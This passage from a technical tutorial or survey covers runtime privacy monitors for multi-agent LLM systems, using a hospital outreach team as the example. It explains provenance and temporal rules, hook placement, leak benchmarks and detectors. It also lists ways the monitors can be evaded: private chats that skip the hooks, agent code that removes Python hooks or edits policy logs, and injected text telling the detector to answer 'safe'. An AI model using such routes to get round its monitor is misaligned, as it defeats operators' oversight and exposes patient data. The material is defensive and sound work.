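Deny(action)     :- ExternalSend(action), Tainted(action), HasSecret(action).
```

The label `Tainted` marks untrusted influence. The first rule applies it to the vendor's document, v3. The second rule is recursive and taints any event that depends on a tainted event, so the label passes from v3 to the agent's next tool call, that call's result and finally the email, v6. The label for secrets starts at v5 and reaches the email in the same way. Since v6 is an external message with both labels, Datalog derives `Deny(v6)` and FORGE stops the email.

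Policies can also contain rules that derive `Allow`. If the rules both allow and deny the same action, the denial takes precedence, so a general permission to send emails would not override the denial of v6. If they do neither, FORGE applies the operator's default.

A rule that looked only at the email could not make this decision reliably, because the agent might write "the merger is on track for March", which contains no name, number or other pattern to search for. The same sentence would be harmless if it came from a press release. The labels also persist through any number of intermediaries. If one agent read the secret file, a second summarized it and a third sent the email, the recursive rule would still connect the email to the file. A developer writing rules for single messages would have to anticipate every step of that route.

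### Adapting the provenance rule to the hospital

The rule requires both labels because it targets prompt injection. It would not stop an honest agent from emailing the sensitive file to an outsider by mistake if the agent had read nothing untrusted. A hospital would need another rule to deny external messages containing patient data unless the recipient has a right to that data.

The rule would also block the hospital's legitimate work. The Outreach agent's messages depend on patient records and, because it drafts them with an outside tool, on untrusted input. Every text to a patient would therefore have the same two labels as an email that sent the patient list to an attacker.

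To separate these two cases, the policy has to consider where the destination came from. Palumbo and colleagues wrote a more detailed policy for this purpose, and its central rules, slightly simplified, are:

```
Deny(action)   :- IsSink(action), Tainted(action),
                  DestValue(action, dest), not Anchored(dest).
Anchored(dest) :- UserRequest(request), contains_identifier(request, dest).
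Anchored(dest) :- KnownDestination(dest).
```

A "sink" is an action that can send data out. If untrusted text may have influenced a sink, the sink's destination must appear in the user's request or in a list that the operator maintains. The hospital could treat the phone numbers in its patient database as known destinations. FORGE would then allow text messages to those numbers but block an email to an address that appeared only in the drafting tool's output. Such rules do not check whether the data belongs to the recipient, so they would let the Outreach agent send one patient's diagnosis to another patient. They also need a companion rule for actions whose destination field is empty, because those actions have no destination to check.

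Group chats make provenance labels less useful. If the Analyst's report goes to all four agents, everything they write afterward gets the "secret" label because the report is part of their input. The flow rules that keep patient records away from the Supervisor and the Epidemiologist would also help FORGE. If the report never enters those two agents' inputs, their messages do not inherit the label from it.

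Provenance rules can have the same flaw as the hospital's freshness rule. Palumbo and colleagues' policy for an airline's customer-service agent requires the user's confirmation before the agent changes a reservation, but the confirmation can come from anywhere earlier in the conversation and need not concern the same reservation. Their policy for a coding agent is stricter. Before the agent can publish its code, each edit needs a successful security scan that depends on that edit, so a scan from before the edit does not count.

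An example with several agents shows that the form of the evidence matters as well. Palumbo and colleagues divided OpenClaw, a personal assistant, into four agents, one each for its owner, the owner's manager, a project team and an outside client. The client's agent may receive unreleased project results only if a vice president's approval is among the events that led to the answer. Under the policy, the word "approved" in a particular tool's output counts as evidence of that approval. This works only if the tool records nothing after a refusal, because "not approved" contains the same word.

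### Choosing between time and provenance

MFOTL could express a rough version of the email rule by forbidding external emails once agents have read both an untrusted document and a secret file. In a team of agents working at once, this would block far too many emails, because the rule checks only whether the reads came before the email, not whether they influenced it. If the Epidemiologist had read a web page and the Analyst had queried the database, no agent could send an external email afterward, even an agent that had seen neither.

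FORGE's Datalog-based language has no built-in notion of time, so a rule such as "within the last hour" needs timestamps as additional facts and explicit arithmetic to compare them. Palumbo and colleagues suggest adding operators like those of MFOTL to simplify time limits and caps on how often an agent may act. MonPoly already supports such caps. One of its standard examples finds users whose withdrawals over 30 days total more than $10,000, and a hospital could use the same kind of rule to limit how many patient records an agent receives in an hour.

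The two approaches may eventually merge. Basin and colleagues report in their retrospective that some newer members of the MonPoly family, such as VeriMon, accept limited forms of recursion. For now, consent and freshness rules are easier to write in Maris, and rules that protect against injected instructions are easier to write in FORGE, so a developer who needs both freshness and provenance has to choose which one to express awkwardly.

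### Drafting rules with a language model

Few developers know temporal logic or Datalog, so both research groups tried having a language model write the rules. Cui and colleagues gave GPT-4o a requirement in English, the signature file listing the available events, and a short syntax guide. The model drafted ten formulas for each of two hospital requirements: patients' phone numbers must not go to the Epidemiologist, and outreach messages require a patient query within the last hour. The researchers checked each formula's syntax with MonPoly, then ran it on invented logs, some containing a violation and some showing a valid workflow.

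| Requirement | Valid syntax | Violations caught | Valid workflows allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No phone numbers to the Epidemiologist | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Patient query within the last hour | 100% | 100% | 90% |

In the one failure, GPT-4o left out the quotation marks around `data_analyst`, so the formula did not match the Analyst's query and blocked a legitimate campaign. It still detected the violation, but only because that log contained no query.

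This is encouraging for translating simple requirements, though two requirements are a very small sample. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes with quotation marks. But a better model would not necessarily fix the freshness rule, because the English phrase "a patient query within the last hour" does not specify which patients. A faithful translation keeps that omission, and a test log without any query cannot reveal it.

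Palumbo and colleagues look for translation errors by checking coverage, which means that every requirement in the original text has at least one rule, and faithfulness, which means that every rule has a basis in the requirement it cites. Their procedure first splits the text into numbered requirements, and each Datalog rule must give the number of its source. To check faithfulness, the procedure has a language model describe the rule in English without seeing the original text, then compares this description with the requirement. Hiding the original keeps the model from reading the intended meaning into a faulty rule.

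The procedure then compares the policy's decisions with those of a language-model judge on recorded conversations, and revises the policy until the two agree or the judge turns out to be wrong. The researchers used the procedure to translate an airline's customer-service policy five times, and tested each translation on three new tasks with five attempts per task. Two translations succeeded on all 15 attempts, as did a policy written by hand, and the worst succeeded on 10.

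Seven of the eight failures across the five translations were cancellations that the policy should have allowed. Under the airline's rules, the customer's reason for canceling matters only if the claim is based on travel insurance. The faulty translations required an acceptable reason for every cancellation, or required the customer to confirm in their most recent message. The judge had missed these errors because the recorded conversations contained only three attempts to cancel, all of which broke the rules, so even a policy that prohibited every cancellation would have agreed with the judge.

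The GPT-4o test had too few kinds of violation, and the airline recordings had no permitted cancellation. Tests should include near misses, such as a recent query about the wrong patients or a second consent after a revocation. People should choose at least some of these cases, because when the same underlying model does both the translating and the judging, as in the airline experiment, it could misread a requirement the same way both times.

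### Extracting rules from privacy policies

Many organizations already describe their data practices in a published privacy policy. *AudAgent*, by Zheng, Chen and Hu, converts these policies into rules that a program can check while an agent is working. Each rule specifies the type of data, how the company collects it, the purpose, the third parties that may receive it, and how long the company may keep it.

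AudAgent has four language models read a privacy policy independently and keeps a type of data only if at least three of them find it. Zheng and colleagues tested this on the privacy policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Gemini and DeepSeek, using one model from each company. Claude found 12 types of data in Anthropic's policy, and AudAgent kept 10. Claude found 20 in Gemini's policy, which has a less standard structure, and AudAgent kept only 12.

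The argument for voting is statistical. If each of M models is right with probability α, their errors are independent, and m of them accept an item, the probability that the item belongs in the policy is

```
1 / (1 + ((1 - α) / α)^(2m - M))
```

If four models are each right 80% of the time and exactly three agree, the probability that those three are right is about 94%. This assumes the models' errors are independent, which Zheng and colleagues acknowledge is an idealization, since the models may share training data. They also estimated each model's accuracy by comparing its answers with the result of the vote, which measures how often the models agree but not how often they are right.

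A vote can also remove a correct answer. OpenAI's policy mentions data from temporary chats in a passage about retention, but only DeepSeek's model identified it, so the vote removed that item. AudAgent treats any sensitive data without a matching rule as a violation, so such an omission leads to a false alarm rather than a leak.

The extracted rules are much coarser than the documents. AudAgent reduces every purpose to "relevant" or "irrelevant" to the agent's task. For example, OpenAI's policy lists account security and more accurate responses as reasons for using location data, and AudAgent labels both "relevant". A rule in this form cannot allow the data for one of those purposes and forbid it for the other.

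None of the four policies explicitly protected US Social Security numbers, so Zheng and colleagues added a built-in rule that forbids agents from collecting or disclosing them. Users can also add their own rules in plain English, such as a ban on sending personal email addresses to outside tools.

A published privacy policy would help the hospital write rules about outside companies, such as the provider of the text-drafting tool. It would help much less with rules inside the team, because privacy policies describe what an organization does with people's data and rarely distinguish between the employees or programs that handle it. A hospital's policy might permit the use of patient records for outreach without naming the agents that need them, so somebody at the hospital still has to draw up the need-to-know table.

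## Placing the monitor where every message must pass

A correct rule has no effect on a route that the monitor does not cover. The hospital's rules keep patient records away from the Epidemiologist in the group chat, but the same records also pass through the database tool, the drafting tool, the agents' logs and any files the team saves. Complete mediation requires a check on every one of these routes, so the developer needs to list them before deciding where to put the monitor.

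### Seven channels

El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), who also ran the experiments on human and agent recipients, built a benchmark called *AgentLeak*. It lists seven channels through which data can leave an agent's private context. The table adds an example of each from the hospital team, along with the leak rates the researchers measured.

| Channel | Hospital example | Runs that leaked |
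|---|---|---|
| Final output | The closing summary for the user | 27.2% |
| Inter-agent messages | The Analyst's query result | 68.8% |
| Tool inputs | Patient details sent to the drafting tool | 62% to 86%, depending on the model |
| Tool results | Records returned by the database | No large-scale measurement |
| Shared memory | The group chat's history | 46.7% |
| Logs | An agent's recorded reasoning | Higher than tool inputs |
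| Artifacts | A saved contact list | No large-scale measurement |

The rates for output, messages and memory come from the main experiment, and those for tool inputs and logs come from a sample of 100 scenarios per model.

Each of the benchmark's 1,000 scenarios gives the agents a task and a set of sensitive fields. The median scenario has 29 such fields, and the task needs only three of them. A run counts as a leak if a field the task does not need appears on a channel. The researchers ran each scenario on five models from 2024, once with a single agent and once with a coordinator that delegates to a worker, which gave 4,979 usable pairs of runs.

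Splitting the work between two agents reduced leaks in the final output from 43.2% of runs to 27.2%. But the two-agent runs also had two internal channels, messages and shared memory, which leaked in 57.8% of runs on average, about 2.1 times the rate for the output.

In 2,076 runs (41.7% of the total), the output was clean but a message or the shared memory leaked. The paper's abstract describes 41.7% as the share of violations that an audit of outputs alone would miss, but these runs make up about 60% of the runs that leaked. In the health-care scenarios, such hidden leaks occurred in 62.4% of runs.

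In these figures, an unneeded field counts as a leak even if it reaches only a trusted teammate. El Yagoubi and colleagues call such a leak a failure to minimize data rather than a breach. The hospital should apply the same standard because its need-to-know table forbids these flows.

Attacks were not the main cause of the leaks, since messages leaked in 69.3% of the main experiment's runs without an attack and in 66.3% of those with the strongest attacks. A smaller test of four frameworks without attacks found lower rates, from 28% to 35%. The choice of scenarios is a more likely reason for this difference than the researchers' explanation, which is that the main experiment included attacks, because its leak rate was about as high without them.

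In a separate test, a filter on the final output reduced the output leak rate from 48% to 1%, but internal channels still leaked in 31% of runs, the same as without the filter. An instruction to protect privacy reduced output leaks to 19% and internal leaks only to 29%. A better filter in the same position would not have reduced the internal leaks, because the internal data never reached it.

Every run that leaked through shared memory also leaked through a message or the output, so auditing memory as well as messages and outputs would not have revealed any more leaking runs. A monitor still has to cover memory, because blocking a message does not remove a copy of the data from memory, where another agent can read it.

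### More agents, more recipients

AgentLeak's main experiment used only two agents, so it could not show where data goes in a larger team. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) ran 485 of AgentLeak's scenarios in six arrangements each, keeping the task, data and permissions the same. Agents beyond the original two were not permitted to receive the protected data.

| Arrangement | Scenarios in which protected data reached an added agent |
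|---|---|
| Coordinator with one worker | 0% |
| Coordinator with six workers | 34.4% to 38.6% |
| Four, seven or ten agents that can all message each other | 43.1% to 47.8% |
| Two-level hierarchy of seven agents | 49.9% to 52.2% |

The ranges cover runs without an attacker and with two levels of attack. The 0% is true by definition, because the smallest arrangement has no added agents. The 52.2% comes from the hierarchy under the stronger attack, though the rate was 49.9% even without an attack.

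Meanwhile, the share of scenarios with a leak on any channel stayed between 60.6% and 62.8% across all six arrangements. A developer who counted only leaks would conclude that the arrangements were about equally safe. The absolute rates call for some caution because, by another of the study's measures, data reached an unauthorized recipient in at least 84% of scenarios in every arrangement, which is hard to reconcile with a total leak rate near 62%. The comparison between arrangements is more reliable, since the researchers used the same scenarios and detector throughout.

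How the agents were connected mattered more than how many there were. Without an attacker, protected data reached an added agent in 45.6% of scenarios with four fully connected agents and 44.7% with ten. The rate also varied widely by model. In the larger arrangements, it was 9.3% to 11.5% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 57.1% to 65.8% for GPT-5-mini. All four models in the study exposed data to added agents, so choosing a model that leaks less would reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

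The monitor has to decide separately for each recipient. If it checked the Analyst's report only once before the broadcast, it could only deliver the records to everyone or withhold them from everyone. Delivering them would expose them to the Epidemiologist, and withholding them would stop the campaign. Ogundoyin and Ikram compared the two approaches on 2,092 detected disclosures that a monitor should have stopped. A policy that considered only the type of data let 50 through, in each case because the scenario permitted the data for someone else. A policy that also considered the recipient stopped all 50.

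The monitor also has to repeat the check at each delivery, because predicting later deliveries works badly. In a test, withholding data from any agent that could pass it on to an unauthorized one would have blocked 14 of 17 legitimate disclosures, since agents often have connections they never use for the data in question. The sample is small, but the same would happen in any group chat, where the Outreach agent can always message the Epidemiologist.

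In the study's records, only messages and memory reads identified a recipient. For other channels, such as logs and saved files, the developer has to decide who counts as the recipient, for example the company that runs a tool or the staff who can open the logs.

### Hooks in AG2 and LangGraph

A hook is a point in a framework's code where the monitor interrupts execution to run a check. Maris adds its hooks by extending the framework's classes, so the developer builds the team from Maris's versions of the agents and the group-chat manager.

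In an AG2 group chat, both Maris designs place a check in the manager's `run_chat` method, just before the manager broadcasts a message. An agent can avoid this check by starting a private chat with another agent, because the manager never handles those messages. Data can also leak to the language model that picks the next speaker, because it reads the shared history. If the monitor masks only the copies it delivers, this model may still receive the original report with every phone number.

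Private chats and fixed sequences use an agent's `send` method instead, and the first Maris design puts a check at the start of it. This check identifies the agent sending the message but not who wrote the text. In a fixed sequence, the developer's code often reads one agent's reply and uses it to choose the next step. If that code copied the Analyst's report into a message from the Supervisor to the Epidemiologist, a rule about messages from the Analyst would not apply. A rule with an asterisk for the sender would still apply. More simply, a new agent, such as the Billing agent, would skip the check if the developer created it from AG2's ordinary class instead of Maris's version.

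For tools, the first design checks the input before the tool runs and the result afterward. These checks do not cover what happens inside the tool. In the first design's hospital tests, the Data Analyst wrote and ran its own code to query the patient database. Such code could upload the records to a website, and the monitor could inspect only the program's text and its printed result. The developer can prevent such uploads by running the code without network access. A narrower tool also helps, such as the second design's `get_patients_by_condition` function, which does not let the agent write its own code.

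Calls to language models need hooks too. The first design checks an agent's input to the model before it leaves and the model's reply when it returns. A tool that calls a hosted model on its own, as a drafting tool may well do, would bypass both checks. The detector in the first design is a language model that reads sensitive messages, so Cui and colleagues run it locally, without tools or external access. They describe no hook on model calls for the second design, under which the providers of the models for the Analyst and the Outreach agent would receive complete patient records.

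LangGraph has no group-chat manager to extend, so the two designs attach the monitor elsewhere. The first uses LangGraph's callbacks, which are functions that run whenever a model, tool or step starts. The second wraps the graph's nodes, which contain the agents and tools, and the edges between them. Data can most easily bypass these checks through the shared State. If the monitor inspects only the latest message, patient records in another part of the State can reach every later agent. A node can also contain any Python function, including one that calls a second agent directly, and then the data never crosses an edge.

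Ogundoyin and Ikram found evidence that shared state affects how far data spreads. In runs of the seven-agent hierarchy where data needed at least one intermediary to reach an added agent, it got there 60.3% of the time on LangGraph but only 2.8% on AutoGen. In AutoGen, each intermediary has to repeat the data in a new message, whereas LangGraph's State keeps the original available. The researchers consider this a plausible explanation but have not ruled out others, such as differences in scheduling.

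All of these hooks depend on the framework's internal code. Cui and colleagues built the first design for AutoGen 0.6.0 and LangGraph 0.2.6, and an update to either framework could add a route that the hooks do not cover. In AG2 1.0, messages that pass through the new hub already bypass any check in the old group-chat manager.

### Wrappers on both sides of A2A

Agents in different programs need a network protocol to communicate. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets an agent publish a description of itself so that others can find it and contact it directly over an encrypted connection. According to *SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025), A2A has no way to specify or enforce a policy on which agents may communicate.

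The second Maris design adds wrappers on both sides of an A2A exchange. A wrapper on the calling side can check a request before it leaves the hospital, and one on the answering side can check the reply before it goes back. Both are useful because each organization has its own data to protect, such as the patient record in the hospital's request or a booking reference in a travel company's reply.

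An agent could bypass the calling wrapper by using a general web tool to send an ordinary request to the same address. The hospital would have to block that tool from contacting other agents, or check its inputs under the same rules. The answering wrapper works only if the other company has installed it. Even if both wrappers work, neither controls what the receiving company does with the record afterward, such as passing it to a subcontractor's agent.

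### Inside or outside the framework

The developer must also decide where the monitor's own code runs. Maris runs inside the framework. FORGE, the provenance-based monitor, places hooks in the framework but keeps its record of events and its policy decisions in components outside the agents. A third option is a gateway, a server that all network traffic must pass through.

| Placement | What it can check | What it misses | Who could tamper with it |
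|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the framework | Messages and tool calls, with the names of the agents | Data sent by code that does not use the framework | Any code in the same process, including code an agent writes |
| Separate process fed by hooks | The events that the hooks report, including from several programs | Anything the hooks do not report | Code in the agents' process could remove the hooks, and an administrator could change the policy |
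| Network gateway | Requests to outside tools, models and agents | Messages between agents in one program | An administrator of the gateway |

A gateway would be a poor way to keep patient records from the Epidemiologist. If all four hospital agents run in one Python program, AG2 delivers the Analyst's report by calling a function, and nothing crosses the network. The gateway could not detect the report until the Epidemiologist's next request to a hosted language model, and by then the agent would already have it. However, a gateway can stop code that uploads patient records without going through AG2, which framework hooks would miss. The gateway would have to decrypt this traffic to inspect it, which would make the gateway another place where patient data could leak.

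An agent that only writes text cannot change the monitor's code, but an agent that runs code in the monitor's process could remove Maris's hooks, because Python lets a running program replace its own functions. It could also edit the policy file or delete entries from the event log. Moving the policy and the log to a separate process, under an account the agents cannot use, would protect both.

Running the monitor in a separate process does not make up for missing hooks. Palumbo and colleagues include the hooks among the components that FORGE's users must trust. Their guarantee holds only if the hooks intercept every relevant action before it takes effect and the recorded events accurately describe what happened. If a developer adds a messaging tool without a hook, FORGE's policy engine never receives requests to check that tool's messages.

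After approving a web request, FORGE's monitor can add the password or access key that the outside service requires. If the agents never hold that password or key, the service rejects any request that bypasses the monitor. The hospital could protect its patient database this way, but the method would not stop agents from sending data to an attacker's website, which would accept data from anyone.

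Speed is a weak reason to keep decisions inside the framework. In Palumbo and colleagues' customer-service tests, the monitor's median decision took less than a millisecond, far less time than a language model takes to write a message.

The choice becomes harder when agents belong to different companies. The hospital cannot install hooks in the drafting company's software or confirm that the company's monitor works, but it can check what it sends and what comes back. The two could instead route their messages through a gateway run by a third party, but that party could then read the patient data. In either case, the hospital needs a contract to govern what happens to a record after delivery.

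Agent names also become less reliable when messages pass between companies. The framework can identify the sender when all the agents run in a single program, but a message from outside the company that is labeled as the drafting agent's could come from anyone. A rule that names a recipient is likewise only as reliable as the evidence of that recipient's identity.

### Identity and access between owners

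SAGA, a system from Northeastern University, provides that evidence. A central service called the Provider keeps a register of users and their agents, and each user decides who may contact their agents. Contact between two agents takes four steps:

1. Each user registers with the Provider, which has an outside service verify that they are a real person. The user then registers an agent with a contact policy and a supply of one-time keys.
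2. When another agent wants to make contact, it asks the Provider. If the recipient's policy permits the contact, the Provider hands over one of the recipient's one-time keys.
3. Both agents use this key to compute a shared secret. The recipient then issues an access token that is tied to the caller's identity, expires after a set time and covers a limited number of requests.
4. The caller attaches the token to every request. When the token runs out, the caller has to ask the Provider for another key.

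A contact policy lists patterns of agent names and assigns a number of keys to each. For example, the drafting company could allow ten keys to any outreach agent from the hospital's domain. If each token covers ten requests, an agent can make at most 100 requests before the company has to supply more keys. Smaller limits reduce the damage a compromised agent can do but require agents to contact the Provider more often. In Syros and colleagues' tests, with ten requests per token and the agents and Provider on different continents, SAGA added less than 0.6% to task time.

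SAGA controls which agents may communicate but not what they send. The agents exchange messages directly, so the Provider never inspects the messages. *SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, NDSS 2026) lists defense against prompt injection as outside its goals. A compromised Outreach agent could send the whole patient list to any agent it is allowed to contact.

The contact policies also protect recipients from unwanted callers, while the hospital needs to stop its own agents from calling the wrong recipient. If an injected instruction tells the Outreach agent to contact an agent that the attacker has registered, that agent's policy will accept the call. The registration might help investigators trace the attacker afterward, but only a rule at the hospital could prevent the leak.

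The two kinds of control could work together. The version of SAGA presented at NDSS can carry A2A messages inside its secure connection. A Maris wrapper at the hospital could check each message's contents before SAGA encrypts it, and SAGA could give the wrapper a verified identity for the agent at the other end. The arrangement would still depend on an honest Provider. Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru showed in *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (2026) that a compromised Provider could permit forbidden contacts. Their most resistant version handled only about 1% as many of the most common requests.

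### Coverage in the hospital system

The hospital can compare the seven channels with its hooks. The table assumes four agents in an AG2 group chat under the second Maris design.

| Channel | What carries patient data | Available check | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final output | The closing summary for the user | Group-chat check, if the user takes part through an agent | The policy needs a rule with the user as recipient |
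| Inter-agent messages | The Analyst's query result | Group-chat check for each recipient | Private chats between agents |
| Tool inputs | Details sent to the drafting and messaging tools | Tool hook | What the tool does with the data |
| Tool results | Records from the database | Check of the format | Rules cannot refer to the contents until an agent sends them |
| Shared memory | The group chat's history | Masking of each agent's copy | Any unmasked history that the manager keeps |
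| Logs | The framework's logs and Maris's event log | None | Both need restricted access |
| Artifacts | Saved contact lists and drafts | Tool hook, if a tool writes the file | Files written by other code |

The event log is easy to overlook because the monitor creates it. Each time the Analyst reports a patient to the Outreach agent, Maris records an event with the patient's ID, first name and phone number, so after a few campaigns the log would be a second patient database. The hospital could delete most of these events after an hour, since the freshness rule needs no older history. It would have to keep consent events longer, because a patient's last consent may be months old, but those events need no name or phone number.

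The seven channels also omit calls to hosted language models. Blocking patient data in these calls would not work for the Analyst or the Outreach agent, because their models need it. The hospital would have to run those two models on its own servers or find a provider it trusts with medical records. The Supervisor and the Epidemiologist could keep using any provider, as long as the monitor masks their copies of the messages before the framework sends them to a model.

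A simple test can reveal routes missing from the table. The hospital adds an invented patient with an unusual name and phone number to the database and runs a campaign that selects this patient. It then searches every agent's history, every tool's recorded input, and all logs and saved files for those details. If the name appears anywhere that the need-to-know table does not allow, a hook or a rule is missing. AgentLeak uses similar markers to confirm that its recording works.

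A clean result is weaker evidence, because the search finds only exact copies. In AgentLeak, 82% of the detected leaks reworded the data, for example by describing a patient's treatment instead of giving the diagnosis code. The test is still easy enough to repeat whenever the hospital adds an agent or a tool, or updates the framework.

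## Deciding whether a message breaks a rule

Once a hook has stopped a message, the monitor has to decide whether delivering it would break a rule. A rule such as "no phone numbers to the Supervisor" is easy to apply once the monitor has detected a phone number in the message, so the main difficulty is detecting it. The monitor can search the text for a pattern of characters, have a language model read it, require agents to put data in typed fields, or trace which earlier events influenced the message. These methods make different kinds of errors, and they take anywhere from microseconds per check to more than a minute per task.

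### Searching for a pattern

The hospital example in AG2's guide uses a regular expression to keep phone and social security numbers from the Planner. With its backslashes corrected, the pattern is:

```
(phone:\s*\d{3}-\d{4})|(ssn:\s*\d{3}-\d{2}-\d{4})
```

The part before the vertical bar matches the label "phone:", any spaces after it, three digits, a hyphen and four digits. The guide's invented patient has the number 555-0123, which matches. Phone numbers in Maris's test data have ten digits, such as 555-187-3622. The pattern requires four digits after "555-", but the next characters are "187-", so the search fails and the Planner receives the number.

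Another pattern in the same guide, `555-\d{3}-\d{4}`, has the opposite problem.

| Text in the message | Pattern with the label | Pattern starting with 555 |
|---|---|---|
| `phone: 555-0123` | Match | Miss |
| `phone: 555-187-3622` | Miss | Match |
| `"phone": "555-0123"` | Miss | Miss |
| `phone: 412-187-3622` | Miss | Miss |

The third row is in JSON, where a quotation mark separates the word "phone" from the colon. The fourth has a different area code. A broader pattern, `\b(\d{3}-)?\d{3}-\d{4}\b`, would match all four rows, but it would also match an invoice number such as 204-1187 and still miss a phone number with spaces instead of hyphens.

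Names are harder to detect because they have no fixed format. One synthetic patient in the Maris tests has the first name "Vania595", so a pattern for letters followed by digits would match that name but miss real patients' names. A search for the word "diabetes" would find the condition but also block the search criteria, which every agent is allowed to receive.

The monitor could search for actual values instead of formats. It can inspect the database's answer at the tool hook, so it could store the names and numbers in that answer and search later messages for them. Cui and colleagues score their tests in a similar way, by comparing what the compromised agent received with the Analyst's query results. Searching for values would find "Vania595" without any pattern for names, but it would miss reworded data, which made up most of the leaks in AgentLeak.

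Logging can expose the data that a safeguard removes. AG2 prints any text that matches its pattern, so the console output of the hospital example contains the phone number that the safeguard removes from the Planner's copy. The guide then includes a check showing that the Planner's history no longer contains phone or social security numbers. But this check appears to look for the same labeled text as the safeguard, so it would also miss any number whose format the safeguard missed.

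Patterns are still useful because they are predictable and take almost no time to run. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026), a study of which rules a program can check by itself, puts the time for a coded check at microseconds, compared with seconds for a language model.

### Asking a language model

The first Maris design has a language model read each message that falls under a rule. The model has no access to tools or the outside world, following a pattern that the programmer Simon Willison described in 2023. A message that tricks the model can therefore only make it return a wrong answer.

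The model's prompt has three variable parts: the type of exchange, the categories of data that the rule forbids, and the message. The model has to answer in JSON. For a message that contains a patient's name and number, the answer might be:

```json
{
  "status": "danger",
  "violations": ["name", "phone_number"],
  "explanation": "The message identifies a patient and gives a phone number."
}
```

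The status is either "safe" or "danger", and "danger" triggers the action that the rule specifies. The prompt also tells the model to treat the placeholder `SENSITIVE_INFO` as safe, so that it does not flag a message that Maris has already masked. (The paper's example of a masked message uses `SENSITIVE_DATA` instead, a mismatch that could confuse a small model.)

Detecting listed data is easier than deciding what to share, as an agent without a rule must. The developer has already decided which flows are acceptable when writing the rule, and ordinary code has matched the sender and recipient to it, so the model only has to determine whether the text contains that data. It can recognize a phone number written in words, such as "her cell is five five five, one eight seven, three six two two", which every pattern above would miss.

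However, the prompt contains only the current message. Suppose a compromised Epidemiologist asks, "Does Vania's number end in 3622?" and the Analyst answers, "Yes." The answer confirms part of a phone number, but the detector would receive only the word "Yes." Cui and colleagues chose a language model partly to find information that the context implies, but this prompt leaves out most of the context. Adding the last few messages would help, but it would also lengthen the prompt and put more patient data in the detector's input.

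The message also enters the same prompt as the detector's instructions, so an attacker could write a message that contains patient data and tells the detector to answer "safe". Isolation limits the damage to a wrong verdict, but that would be enough to let the data through. Cui and colleagues tested four styles of prompt injection, all of which tried to make an agent request or reveal data. None targeted the detector, so the tests provide little evidence of how well it would resist one that did.

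The hospital example in AG2's guide uses GPT-4o mini, a hosted model, as its detector. Every message the detector checks goes to an outside company, including drafts that contain patients' names. A hospital that wants to keep patient data on its own servers would have to replace the model.

A Datalog rule in FORGE can also call a language model. Palumbo and colleagues used this in OpenClaw, the personal assistant that they divided into four agents. When the manager's agent asks whether the owner is free this week, the owner's agent may say when the owner is busy but not why. The rule first checks which agents are involved, then calls a model to check whether the answer gives reasons such as medical appointments or family events. In the published example, the check caught the first answer, which mentioned doctor's appointments and a dinner with the owner's parents. Palumbo and colleagues warn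 that a cleverly worded answer could get past the model, and that nobody has yet measured how often this happens under attack.

Even a low error rate becomes a problem over many messages. If a detector misses forbidden data in 5% of the messages that contain it, and a task produces 14 such messages, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.95^14, or about 51%, assuming the errors are independent. *Not Self-Decidable* argues that a single grade for a whole response can be somewhat imprecise, because errors average out over many responses, but a monitor has to judge every action an agent takes.

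### Dividing the judgment between models

Giving a language model less to do at once can make it more reliable. *1-2-3 Check* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) divides a privacy task among three agents. An Extractor lists the events in a text, a Checker labels each event private or public, and an Executor writes the final output.

Their main test used meetings from the ConfAIde benchmark. Three people discuss a secret about a fourth person, along with some public information, and the fourth person then joins. The system has to write a summary that includes the public information and leaves out the secret. The researchers varied whether the Checker passed on everything with privacy labels or only the public items, and whether the Executor could also read the original transcript. These are the results for GPT-4o:

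| Arrangement | Leaked the secret | Omitted public information | Made either mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 23.0% | 12.0% | 26.3% |
| One agent that works through the steps | 2.0% | 32.5% | 34.0% |
| Three agents, labeled items and transcript | 5.0% | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Three agents, labeled items only | 8.5% | 10.0% | 17.5% |
| Three agents, public items and transcript | 15.0% | 9.0% | 23.5% |
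| Three agents, public items only | 15.0% | 8.5% | 23.0% |

The paper's headline result is that leakage fell from 23% to 5%. But omissions rose from 12% to 20% in the same arrangement, so the share of summaries with either mistake hardly changed. Giving the Executor the labeled items without the transcript best balanced the two errors.

A single agent that followed the same steps as the three agents leaked even less, at 2.0%, but omitted public information in almost a third of summaries. Dividing the work therefore did more to preserve useful content than to prevent leaks. This matters for a monitor because a detector that flags too much will interrupt legitimate work. A hospital concerned only about leaks might prefer the single agent.

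The arrangement in the last row of the table is the closest to a reference monitor. The Executor received only the items that had passed the Checker, so it could reveal the secret only if the earlier agents had let some of it through. The leak rate of 15.0% is therefore roughly the rate at which the filter failed. With Llama 3.1 70B, the same arrangement leaked in 9.0% of cases but omitted public information in 26.0%. Both models are old, and newer ones may filter better, but splitting the work among agents still required an accurate detector.

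Li and colleagues also traced errors from one agent to the next. When the Executor had no transcript, private information remained in 33.0% of cases after GPT-4o's Checker and in 79.5% after Llama's. By the end, the rates had fallen to 20.5% and 67.0%, so the Executors removed some of what the Checkers had missed. These rates are much higher than the models' leak rates in the main results, so they are more useful for comparing the two models than for predicting leakage. The researchers conclude that the strongest available model should do the checking.

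On PrivacyLens, the three-agent arrangement raised the share of cases without a leak by 15 to 19 percentage points for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Average helpfulness fell only slightly, from 2.56 to 2.53 out of 3. OpenAI's o3 protected private information in more than 92% of cases, but its helpfulness was below 1.6.

A monitor could use the first two roles, with one model listing the facts in a message and another comparing them with the forbidden categories. Each check would then need at least two model calls in sequence. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the extra delay may make their method impractical in live settings such as customer support, and that developers have to write the categories and privacy rules separately for each field, such as medicine or law.

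### Checking typed messages with MonPoly

The second Maris design checks a typed message in six steps:

1. Maris validates the agent's JSON against the action specification and has the agent retry after an error.
2. An event parser turns the message into predicates, one for each combination of recipient and list item.
3. Maris adds the predicates to the event log with the current time.
4. MonPoly evaluates the negation of each relevant rule against the log.
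5. Maris reads MonPoly's output. An empty output means that the message complies with the rule.
6. If the output contains a violation, Maris applies the rule's action.

Suppose the Data Analyst reports 40 patients to the group chat. The other three agents are all recipients, so the parser produces 40 × 3 = 120 predicates. For one of the patients, they look like this:

```
send_patient_query_results("data_analyst", "supervisor", "P0006", "Vania595", "555-187-3622")
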